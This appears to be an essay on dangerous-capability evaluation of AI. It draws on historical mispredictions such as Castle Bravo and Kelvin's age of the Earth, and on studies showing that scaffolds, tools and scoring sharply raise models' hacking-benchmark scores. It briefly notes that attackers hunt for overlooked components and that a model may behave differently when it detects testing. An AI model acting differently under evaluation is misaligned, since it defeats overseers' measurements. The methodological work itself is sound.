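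Bravo is remembered mainly for its fallout, the radioactive debris that came down on inhabited atolls to the east. *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), a Joint Task Force Seven memorandum written six weeks after the test, estimated that people on Rongelap had received 100 to 130 roentgens of radiation. The limit for the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff was 3.9 roentgens. The task force first evacuated 28 American servicemen from Rongerik, then 82 people from Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae on 3 March, two days after the test, and 154 from Utirik the next day. It did not evacuate the 401 people of Ailuk, mainly because it estimated their total dose at less than 20 roentgens.

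Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 island residents who received too much radiation. The fallout also hit the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have aggravated. The National Security Archive describes the health effects on the people of Rongelap as severe. Some islands remained uninhabitable for years.

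Many accounts, including the one from Brookings, attribute this contamination to the miscalculated yield. Kunkle and Ristvet disagree. They accept that the high yield made the fallout worse, but they argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls anyway, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. They compare Bravo with Union, a later Castle test of about 7 megatons. Union's cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread 45 miles wide within ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's. Every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap.

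They also reject the explanation of a shift in the wind, which Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the press at the time. According to the task force's memorandum, the wind forecast was essentially correct, with errors of about 10 degrees at the important heights.

The forecasters made a different mistake. They expected debris that reached the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather, to stay there and add little to nearby fallout. Their main evidence was Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952 and the only earlier explosion of comparable size. After Mike, surveyors could account for only about 5% of the debris, and most of the rest seemed to have dispersed high in the atmosphere. The forecasters also modelled the cloud as a source with a radius of about 15 miles.

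Bravo contradicted both assumptions. According to the memorandum, an appreciable part of the fallout must have come from the stratosphere, in particles large enough to fall quickly, and the source was about a hundred miles across. The explosion took place on a coral reef, which supplied plenty of large particles.

This inertness assumption had serious consequences. Before the Mike test, the task force had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. The planners tried to avoid evacuations for the Castle series, partly because Mike had seemed so clean. According to the memorandum, nobody evacuated the islands before Bravo because the task force expected no significant fallout there.

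Wellerstein thinks the planners could have known better. The Mike test had also taken place on a reef and produced very similar contamination, but the wind carried it over open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. The readings were low because of where the instruments were, and the planners took them as evidence that such explosions produced little fallout.

### The story in writing on AI safety

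Writers on AI risk have continued to tell the lithium-7 version since the correction. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay on the dangers of artificial superintelligence, opens with it more than a year and a half after Bates and Chadwick's article. Nielsen writes that the designers believed lithium-7 would be inert, and that its unexpected conversion to tritium almost tripled the yield. He calls dangerous possibilities in nature that people do not understand until it is too late "the Castle Bravo problem", and he expects superintelligent AI to uncover them much faster than humans have.

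*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the story a smaller part. It argues that Enrico Fermi could run the first nuclear reactor safely in 1942 because he had worked out in advance how it would behave, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. It mentions Castle Bravo as a qualification, to show that even Fermi might have been surprised: "it turned out that lithium-7 was not actually inert".

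That sentence is literally true, because lithium-7 does produce tritium, but it is wrong to call this the cause of the excess yield. Both arguments need only a case in which very capable scientists badly underestimated something dangerous, and Bravo is still one. The correction does more to weaken the idea of an undiscovered phenomenon, because if the fault lay in the equations of state, the designers knew about the physics involved but calculated it poorly.

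Listing the components that nobody has studied well and testing those first seems a sensible precaution for dangerous capability evaluations, as it would have been in 1954, when the designers had little basis for estimating what lithium-7 would do. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, better measurements of lithium-7 would not have corrected the prediction. An evaluator could likewise check the most obvious gap, find that it makes little difference, and still be wrong about the total. The evaluator would therefore also need a margin for errors that nobody has identified, as Ogle had.

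The correction is also relevant to how people explain failures. If a released model is far more capable than its evaluation suggested, people will probably first blame whichever component the evaluators were known to have neglected, such as a missing tool. Evaluators can often check this with a quick rerun. No one published the equivalent check on lithium-7 for seventy years. The debris in the stratosphere is a better example than lithium-7 of something at Castle Bravo that was wrongly assumed to be inert.

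## Four other overlooked components in the physical sciences

Castle Bravo is hard to learn from because the calculations are secret. Four other failed predictions are better documented. They concern a reactor that shut itself down, the hole in the ozone layer, chemical reactions that seemed to work without metal, and an estimate of the Earth's age that was far too low. In each case someone left out a component that mattered, and scientists could later check which one.

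### Xenon in Hanford's B Reactor

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the first large reactor built to make plutonium. It held uranium in aluminium tubes that ran through a block of graphite. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and the reaction continues only if other materials don't absorb too many of these neutrons. The designers measured how strongly each material absorbed neutrons and calculated that about 1,500 tubes of fuel would be enough.

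The reactor started just after midnight on 27 September 1944 and ran normally until about three in the morning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Its power then dwindled until the chain reaction stopped. After some hours it could start again, but its power faded in the same way.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms inside the fuel. Some fragments of split uranium turn into iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of between six and seven hours. The xenon has a half-life of about nine hours. The Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, reports in its official history that xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times more readily than any previously known element. The physicists identified it partly by timing how quickly the reactor recovered. Chien-Shiung Wu and Emilio Segrè had already measured the isotope's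 half-life, but Wu had held back the paper because it also dealt with nuclear fission.

The designers had missed xenon because they had taken their measurements at or close to zero power, as Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalls from his own work on the project. At low power, most xenon nuclei decay before a neutron reaches them. In a reactor running steadily, the fraction that absorb a neutron first is

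σφ / (λ + σφ)

where σ is the xenon's cross section, φ is the flow of neutrons through the fuel and λ is the rate at which xenon decays. Suppose that at full power a xenon nucleus is as likely to absorb a neutron as to decay, so that the fraction is one half. With 250 times fewer neutrons it is 1/251, or 0.4%. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives the design power as 250,000 kilowatts, against an initial 1,000 for the X-10 pilot reactor in Tennessee. The two reactors differed in size, so the neutron flow did not differ by exactly that factor, but the example shows how a serious loss at Hanford could be barely noticeable in Tennessee. The Manhattan District history observes that if xenon had absorbed neutrons even more strongly, the test reactors would probably have revealed it and the designers would have allowed for it.

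The reactor had 2,004 tubes, about a third more than the calculation required. Accounts differ on who was responsible for the extra tubes. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, who led the design work at the chemical company DuPont, and says a margin of one third was normal practice in chemical engineering. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* credits another DuPont engineer, George Graves, whose colleagues wrote a poem about his insistence on "stuff to spare". Some of the physicists had complained that the company was too cautious.

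The engineers may also have anticipated this kind of problem. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, an internal report from 1952, states that people had expected strongly absorbing fission products before construction and had provided spare capacity without knowing which isotopes would be responsible. If so, the designers knew that some fission products might absorb neutrons, though not how strongly, and had not simply assumed that the products were inert.

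With 901 tubes loaded, the reactor could sustain only about 3 megawatts. Once the physicists understood the xenon, they forecast 216 megawatts with all 2,004 tubes, and more later as neutrons gradually destroyed impurities in the reactor. The Manhattan District calls the forecasts remarkably accurate, and the reactor did reach its rated power. The extra tubes made the difference between full power and much less, and Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont said afterwards that they had saved the project. But a reactor that could sustain 3 megawatts on 901 tubes would presumably have run on 1,500 too, though far below its design power.

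The spare fuel also created a hazard. After a long shutdown the xenon was gone, so the reactor had far more fuel than it needed and could gain power too fast. The designers had fitted nine control rods, though theory called for about three, and operators needed the extra rods to hold the reactor safely at start-up.

There is little doubt that xenon was the cause. The isotope's half-life matched the reactor's recovery time, the forecasts based on it came true, and by 1952 Hanford's engineers could predict xenon's effect with some precision.

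### Chlorine on polar clouds

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere. A chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it each time. In the models that followed, most of the chlorine did little damage because it soon ended up in two fairly unreactive "reservoir" gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

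The forecasts became less alarming as measurements of the reactions improved. By 1984 the US National Research Council expected CFCs to reduce total ozone by about 2 to 4% over many decades, with the greatest loss around 40 kilometres up.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, in October, the southern spring, had fallen by roughly a third, from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. The forecast was a global average, so it isn't directly comparable with a measurement for one month at one place. But no model had predicted anything like this loss for any place or season, and most of the missing ozone turned out to be less than 25 kilometres up, where the models had predicted little damage.

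The models included reactions between gases but left out reactions on surfaces. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react as gases. Chemists had seen them react on the walls of laboratory vessels, but this looked like an experimental nuisance because the stratosphere has no walls and very few clouds. In winter, however, the stratosphere over Antarctica gets cold enough (below about −78°C) for thin clouds of ice and nitric acid to form.

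Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed in 1986 that the two reservoir gases react on these cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes into the air, and when the sun returns in spring, light splits it into atoms that attack ozone. The nitric acid stays in the particles, which removes nitrogen compounds that would otherwise turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. Large ozone losses therefore require both the clouds and sunlight. The surface reaction would appear negligible in a model of the sunlit atmosphere at middle latitudes, and also in a model of the dark polar winter, because chlorine gas does little without light.

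Solomon's explanation was one of several. Farman and his colleagues also suspected CFCs, but the reaction scheme they proposed was wrong. Other scientists suggested that rising air had carried ozone-poor air upwards, or that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. These theories predicted different amounts of certain gases in the air. In 1986, Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica, where researchers found far more reactive chlorine than gas reactions alone could explain. They also found very low levels of nitrogen dioxide, which contradicted the solar theory.

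In 1987, laboratory experiments showed that the reaction is fast on ice. The same year, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and recorded chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, rising sharply as ozone fell. Together these results established both the missing reaction and its effect in the atmosphere about as firmly as possible without a controlled experiment on the atmosphere itself.

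### Palladium in "metal-free" reactions

Chemists often use the Suzuki reaction to join two ring-shaped groups of carbon atoms, for instance when making drugs. It normally needs a palladium catalyst, which is expensive and toxic, so a version without palladium would be valuable. Leadbeater and Marco (2003), at King's College London, reported one in *Transition-Metal Free Suzuki*. According to the paper's supporting information, they used all their chemicals as purchased.

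*Metal free (?) coupling reactions*, a blog post retelling an essay by Leadbeater, describes how his group, worried about contamination, had a student work in a laboratory cleared of metals, with new glassware and fresh reagents. After the group moved to the United States, the coupling reaction began to behave oddly. The chemists eventually found about 50 parts per billion of palladium (50 milligrams per tonne) in the sodium carbonate, an ordinary ingredient of the reaction. New glassware could not keep the palladium out because it came in with the fresh reagents. Leadbeater's group published a reassessment in 2005.

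Such a small amount can be enough because the reaction does not use up the catalyst, so each palladium atom can join many pairs of molecules. Chemists have since run such reactions on purpose with as little as 50 parts per billion of palladium, and finished them in about five minutes.

A similar claim failed in 2021. Yu, Xu and their co-workers reported that an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic compound, could catalyse the Suzuki reaction without any metal. They had used palladium to make the amine, so they checked that none was left. The amine still worked after they treated it with a scavenger, a material that binds palladium, and they measured less than one part per billion of palladium in it by mass spectrometry.

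Avanthay, Bedford and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying palladium culprits in amine catalysis*, investigated the claim in several university and industrial laboratories. The amine worked when they made it by the published recipe, with yields as high as 98 or 99% for some products, but did nothing when they made it with copper or iron in place of palladium. In one of these comparisons, the chemists tested both samples without knowing which method had produced each.

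They could also remove the palladium from an active sample. The amine no longer worked after they recrystallised it. In another experiment, they drew the metal out onto an electrode. The amine gave a 78% yield before this treatment and none afterwards, even though they used five times as much in the second run.

The earlier checks had missed the palladium because it was in an unusually stable form. A sample has to be broken down chemically before mass spectrometry, and the original procedure had evidently been too mild. With a harsher procedure, Avanthay and colleagues measured 7,500 micrograms of palladium per gram in their own sample, which was millions of times the reported limit and nearly half the palladium used to make the sample. The scavenger also reacted too slowly to remove all the palladium.

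Finally, they identified two palladium compounds that passed through purification with the amine, and made them separately. One gave a 76% yield at a loading of only 0.004%. This explanation of a failed prediction is unusually secure because the amine did not work without palladium, while the palladium compounds worked without the amine.

When the chemists made the amine with a different palladium catalyst, however, it was inactive, apparently because that form of palladium did not remain after purification. A laboratory that made the amine this way would never have seen the effect. Avanthay and colleagues describe the original group as "highly unlucky" in its choice of method.

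### Heat transport and the age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tried to work out the Earth's age from the rate at which it loses heat. He assumed that the planet began uniformly hot and had cooled ever since by conduction, in which heat spreads through a material that does not itself move. As the cold outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. The steepness near the surface therefore gives the age:

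t = ΔT² / (πκG²)

Here ΔT is the difference between the initial temperature and the surface temperature, G is the rise in temperature per kilometre of depth, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, or how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took an initial temperature of 3,900°C and a rise of 36°C per kilometre. With a diffusivity of about 1.2 square millimetres per second, the formula gives just under 100 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he put the Earth's age between 24 million and 400 million years, and he later settled on about 20 million.

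The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Kelvin's upper limit was too low by a factor of 11 and his final figure by a factor of more than 200. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, American Scientist, 2007) reports that modern values in Kelvin's calculation still give only 24 million to 96 million years, so better measurements would not have brought him close to the true age.

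Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer, although most people blame his error on not knowing about radioactivity. Radioactive decay inside the Earth supplies about half the heat now leaving the planet, but in Kelvin's model, conduction could bring heat to the surface only from the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years. That layer contains about 5% of the volume of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Radioactive heat produced any deeper would still be trapped below.

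John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the larger error in 1894, before anyone had discovered radioactivity. He suggested that heat moves much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. If the interior flows, even slowly, rising hot rock can replace the heat that escapes and keep the temperature gradient near the surface steep for far longer. Perry calculated that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a fluid interior, the measurements allowed an age of up to 2 or 3 billion years. Computer models of the mantle have since supported his reasoning.

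Kelvin had reason to dismiss flow, because studies of the tides that the Moon raises in the solid Earth had shown that much of the mantle is as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock that is rigid over hours can still flow over a billion years. In his published answer, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin attacked Perry's separate suggestion that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. He said he had learned that there was no ground for it. Even if he was right, this didn't refute the argument about flow.

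The radioactive explanation spread partly through an anecdote. The physicist Ernest Rutherford lectured on radioactive heat in 1904 with the elderly Kelvin in the audience. He liked to recall that he pleased Kelvin by saying Kelvin had limited the Earth's age only "provided no new source of heat was discovered". England, Molnar and Richter suspect that the story's charm and Rutherford's fame helped this mistaken explanation survive.

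The geophysicist David Stevenson agrees about the main error, arguing in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (2010) that the Earth's interior would very probably flow even if it contained no radioactive material. He adds that Kelvin could have got roughly the right answer by dividing the planet's total heat by the rate at which it loses heat, which gives about 10 billion years with current figures.

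But an unknown source of energy did mislead Kelvin about the Sun. He believed that the Sun shone by using up energy released as gravity pulled it together, and that this energy could last no more than 100 million years. Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, contends that this limit was the real obstacle to accepting an older Earth. Kelvin's calculation for the Earth rested on shaky assumptions, and in Stacey's view it would have carried little weight without the matching result for the Sun. Radioactivity contributes almost nothing to the Sun's output, so physicists could not reconcile the Sun's age with an older Earth until they recognised nuclear fusion in the 1930s. Even if they had fully accepted Perry's correction to the Earth calculation in 1895, the Sun would still have seemed too young.

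### What evaluators can learn from the four cases

Three of the neglected components were unimportant in the conditions that scientists had studied. Xenon hardly affected reactors at low power, the chlorine reservoirs hardly react with each other as gases, and the mantle hardly flows during a tide. The mistake was to assume the same at much higher power, in polar clouds or over billions of years. Evaluators who find that a tool adds nothing in runs of 30 messages have likewise learned little about runs of 3,000. They can at least list how expected use differs from the test and examine the largest differences first. At Hanford, a 250-fold increase in power would have been near the top of such a list.

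The ozone hole is also a real example of how testing components separately can fail. The clouds and the sunlight would each have caused little damage alone, just as the debugger and the larger budget in the earlier invented example mattered only together.

Evaluators risk missing important components if they rank them by size and ignore the small ones. A tiny amount of palladium in the sodium carbonate had a large effect because it acted repeatedly on the step that limited the whole reaction. A short hint in a prompt could work similarly if it gets an agent past the one step where it always fails. Large components can also be unimportant. Radioactivity supplies half of the Earth's heat flow but hardly changes Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, because of where the heat is produced. Evaluators therefore have to ask what is limiting the model and whether the component would relieve that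 limit.

At Hanford, the spare tubes helped before anyone knew what was wrong, as Ogle's safety distances did at Castle Bravo. Such a margin is enough only if it is at least as large as the error. Hanford's margin of one third was barely enough. Bankoff recalls that the reactor levelled out with about 1,950 of its 2,004 tubes in use. A margin of one third would not have covered the error in Kelvin's estimate, which was too low by a factor of at least 11.

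The amine experiments are probably the best model for evaluators who want to know whether a particular component matters. Yu and Xu looked for palladium and found none, but their methods could not detect the form that was there. Making the amine without palladium avoided the problem. Evaluators can do the equivalent by running the same tasks with and without the component. They also need to check that the component was working in the runs that were meant to include it. A web search tool that returns an error every time will show zero measured gain, whether or not a working one would help.

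Kelvin's two estimates show that tests can agree and still be wrong. The Earth and the Sun seemed to give independent evidence for a similar age, which strengthened Kelvin's confidence, but the two calculations were wrong for different reasons. Several low scores on capability evaluations can also agree and be wrong. If every test used the same basic scaffold, they may even share a single fault.

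People can also correct a failed prediction and still misunderstand why it failed. Geologists who blamed the omission of radioactivity were right that the Earth was old, but they overlooked the flow of the mantle. According to England, Molnar and Richter, this oversight made it easier to keep resisting the idea that continents move. As with lithium-7, the known omission was a plausible explanation for the error, but including the missing quantity in the calculation made little difference.

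### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These cases are known because the predictions failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail. Scientists leave many components out of every calculation, and hardly anyone writes about the omissions that do no harm. Even the Hanford designers got most of their assumptions right, and Bankoff calls their nearly correct estimate of the fuel needed to start the reactor a triumph. Estimating how often evaluators wrongly treat a component as inert would require counting the components that made no difference as well as those that did.

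Physical components also keep the same properties from one system to the next. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons just as strongly in every reactor, so once physicists had measured its absorption, later designers could use the figure. But the gain from a web browser or a new scaffold changes with the model that uses it.

The physicists at Hanford could forecast the reactor's power with 2,004 tubes after running it with far fewer, because they knew the equations for neutrons and radioactive decay. Nobody has comparable equations for how an agent's success depends on its tools and budget. Evaluators can extend a trend beyond the data, but they have less reason to trust the result.

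Another difference is that attackers will deliberately look for components that evaluators missed, try many of them, and keep whatever works, whereas nobody was trying to make xenon stop the reactor. Thousands of ordinary users also write scaffolds and share the good ones. People may therefore quickly find an active component that would rarely come to light by accident. Unlike a chlorine molecule, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

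Atmospheric scientists could not rerun an Antarctic winter without clouds, and Perry could not watch the mantle for a million years. Evaluators can experiment more easily, because they can copy the model, restore the sandbox to its starting state and change a single component, often within a day.

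## Tools, scaffolds and answer formats

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran an experiment of this kind on a hacking test that Meta had published two months earlier. They kept the tasks but changed how the models could work on them, using a system they called Project Naptime. On one group of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. They published enough figures to separate some of the causes of the rise.

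### A hacking test with and without tools

In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) set out to track how well language models could exploit software flaws, because a breakthrough could have serious consequences for cybersecurity. Each test program contained a flaw, and the model had to supply an input that would exploit it. Most of the programs were short and generated at random, so that models could not have memorised the answers.

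One group of tasks involved buffer overflows. A buffer is a stretch of memory with a fixed size. If a program copies in more text than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The model had to work out the length and content of an input that would overflow the buffer and change a neighbouring variable to a suitable value. It scored 0.5 for overwriting the variable and 1.0 for also getting the value right.

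GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on these tasks. Meta's team concluded that models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", in a passage that Glazunov and Brand quote. But the model had to reply with only the answer, in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. It received the program's full source code but could not run the program, see what happened and try again, as a human researcher would.

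Naptime let the model reason at length, take up to 16 steps per attempt and use four tools. A code browser showed parts of the program, and a Python tool did calculations and built precise inputs. A debugger let the model pause the running program and inspect its memory. The fourth tool let the model submit an answer for automatic checking or give up. The table shows average buffer overflow scores, counting the model's best score on each task across the attempts allowed. The scores for bare answers come from Glazunov and Brand's rerun of Meta's test.

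| Model | Bare answer, 1 attempt | Bare answer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 compares a single attempt with ten or more. Repetition alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.20 after 20 attempts, and all of those successes were partial. The model's answers varied so much in length that some fell by chance within the four-byte range that earns 0.5. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected repetition to stop helping at around 0.5. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt.

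That gain of 69 points over a single bare answer could have come from the room to reason, the chance to correct mistakes, or the tools themselves. Glazunov and Brand did not remove these one at a time, so nobody can tell from their figures how much the debugger contributed.

Gemini 1.5 Flash's results are a real case of the pattern in the earlier invented example of the debugger and the larger budget. Naptime raised the model's score by 1 point on a single attempt, and allowing 20 attempts without Naptime also raised it by 1 point. Combining the two raised it by 26 points. An evaluator who tried each change separately would have judged both inert. Extra attempts help only if each one has some chance of succeeding, and Naptime created that chance.

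The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt did not include the fact that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, scoring 0.21 with it and 0.19 without it after 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand suspect that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from such a system, because it has to request the source code, write working Python, run the target and report the result, all in one attempt. But they also expected the extra sentence in the prompt to help GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small gain therefore doesn't prove that the tools were useless to the model, since another component may have limited its score.

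Meta's team had written that models had a way to go before performing well on the benchmark. Naptime disproved this within two months, using a model the team had tested. Their other claim, that models were unlikely to disrupt real attacks, probably still held. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. The test programs always contain a flaw, which the attacker always reaches in the same way, whereas much of the work on a large system is finding where to look. The missing components therefore mattered for the claim about the benchmark but perhaps not for the claim about real attacks, although the low scores were poor evidence for either. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's next version, used similar puzzles to test Llama 3 405B and reported that it did not have "breakthrough exploitation capabilities".

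### From 29% to 95% on school-level challenges

In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an even simpler way to raise scores. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, they used well-known prompting methods and ordinary tools to reach 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level. They contrasted this with the 29% that Google DeepMind had reported nine months earlier.

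DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, which solved 24 of 81 challenges. Palisade used GPT-4o to choose commands and o1-preview to make plans, and the pair solved 81 of 85 with five attempts at each. The difference of 66 percentage points reflects newer models as well as a better scaffold and better tools.

The team also ran comparisons that kept the model the same. The benchmark's original scaffold allowed ten commands per attempt and showed the model only its last five. With this scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges with one attempt and 43 with ten, a gain of 20 percentage points. GPT-4 solved 40 with one attempt and 53 with ten, a gain of 15 points.

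The team then gave GPT-4o its full history, more hacking software and a stricter reply format, and had it write down a thought before each command, a method called ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). With these changes and still only ten turns per attempt, GPT-4o solved 83% of the challenges, though that figure may rest on several attempts. In the original scaffold, it had solved about 50% with ten attempts. If the 83% took no more than ten, the changes to the scaffold and tools added about 33 percentage points.

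To find out which changes mattered most, Turtayev and colleagues took their best configuration and altered one part at a time, always with five attempts. Going back to the original way of reading the model's commands reduced the number of challenges solved by eight. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to ten reduced it by four, and removing the planning step, the extra software or the longer time limit for commands reduced it by three each. The team seems to have measured each change only once, so a drop of three could easily be chance.

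Extra hacking software may be nearly inert in this configuration, where an agent without a particular program can write a short script to do the same job, and has 30 turns and five attempts to do so. The software might add more to a weaker scaffold. Removing components one at a time from a strong configuration can mislead, just as adding them one at a time to a weak one can, because the remaining components may make up for the missing one. The team also kept ReAct in place throughout these tests, although they considered it their most important improvement.

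Another group had reached 72% on the same benchmark with EnIGMA, a more elaborate scaffold, and credited its interactive tools. The Palisade team prohibited interactive tools and scored higher. The tools may still have helped in EnIGMA, but a good score clearly did not require them.

Memorised answers may have inflated all these scores. The agent sometimes guessed flags from other challenges, which suggests that some challenges were in its training data. When the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those were probably easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Memorisation affects comparisons within one model less, because the model had the same memory in every configuration.

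### Answer formats and scoring

The Palisade agent solved eight fewer challenges when it went back to the original way of reading commands, which shows how much a reply format can matter. The team's improved version used an OpenAI feature that forces a reply into fixed fields, which helped the agent write valid commands and submit flags in the correct form. Without such help, a model may know what to do and still fail because the scaffold can't interpret its reply. Meta's format, by contrast, made answers easy to read but stopped models from writing out any reasoning first.

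Scoring can also hide capability. In another part of Meta's test, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Glazunov and Brand recompiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, which makes crashes more consistent by stopping a program when it accesses memory incorrectly. Without any improvement in the model, GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single bare answer doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 because the evaluators recorded more of its successes.

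Some scores on the same tasks were too high. Many of the programs had a check that crashed on any unusual character, so a model could succeed without finding the intended vulnerability. Naptime had raised the best score on these tasks from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76. After Glazunov and Brand removed the faulty check, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it, at 20 attempts each. Naptime still helped a great deal, but the gain was 0.23 rather than the 0.52 in the original comparison.

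Some scoring faults appear only when models become good enough to expose them. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In December 2025, the team that runs it checked the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by hand and raised its score from 78% to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the errors, which included cases where the automatic grader marked the agent wrong for using a correct method that the benchmark's designers had not foreseen. Such cases were much less apparent when the benchmark was built, because the best agents then scored around 20%. A strict grader that is inert for weak models may therefore still lower the scores of stronger ones.

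### Three scaffolds on the same tasks

The hacking studies were designed to raise scores, and compared a carefully improved scaffold with somebody else's basic one. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, instead chose three scaffolds and registered his predictions in advance, then ran the same five models with each scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. It doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but dangerous capability evaluations require many of the same skills.

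The simplest scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model served as a planner that proposed steps, an actor that carried them out, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, and a fresh run of the same model carried it out. Starace ran each question three times in each scaffold. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder of two levels, excluding runs that failed because of a software fault.

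| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest difference within one model is 28 points, for Opus, with faulty runs excluded. It shrinks to 14 if those runs count as failures. The fault affected only the Claude models and occurred after the software had dropped earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space, so the excluded runs may have been longer and harder than average. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

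The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct scaffold came with a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and he acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the tools.

The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they offer a cleaner comparison. Opus's scores with them differed by only about 1 point, so the large gap mentioned above may come more from the browser than from how the scaffold organised the work. Which scaffold did better depended on the model. The one with three roles scored 26 points higher with Haiku but 11 points lower with Gemini.

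Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. He concluded that this was wrong, because the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions was as large for Opus as for Haiku. But that conclusion depends on the results for ReAct, which used different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as he predicted. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit this pattern, and three Claude models are too few to establish a trend. The study gives evaluators no good reason to assume that tools and scaffolds will become inert as models improve, but it doesn't firmly show that they won't.

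All five models also ran with reasoning switched off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may be less useful when the model already reasons at length before acting, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. It normally uses two fairly general scaffolds of its own. Critics suspected that these led METR to underestimate models, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds they sell to programmers. This gave METR a practical reason to check its scaffolds.

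In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more complicated METR scaffold. It then resampled its results many times to see how stable the rankings were. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which slightly favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

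To make the comparison fair, METR read the logs of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own, and rescored correct answers that its grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. Earlier trials with three other models had not shown major improvements either.

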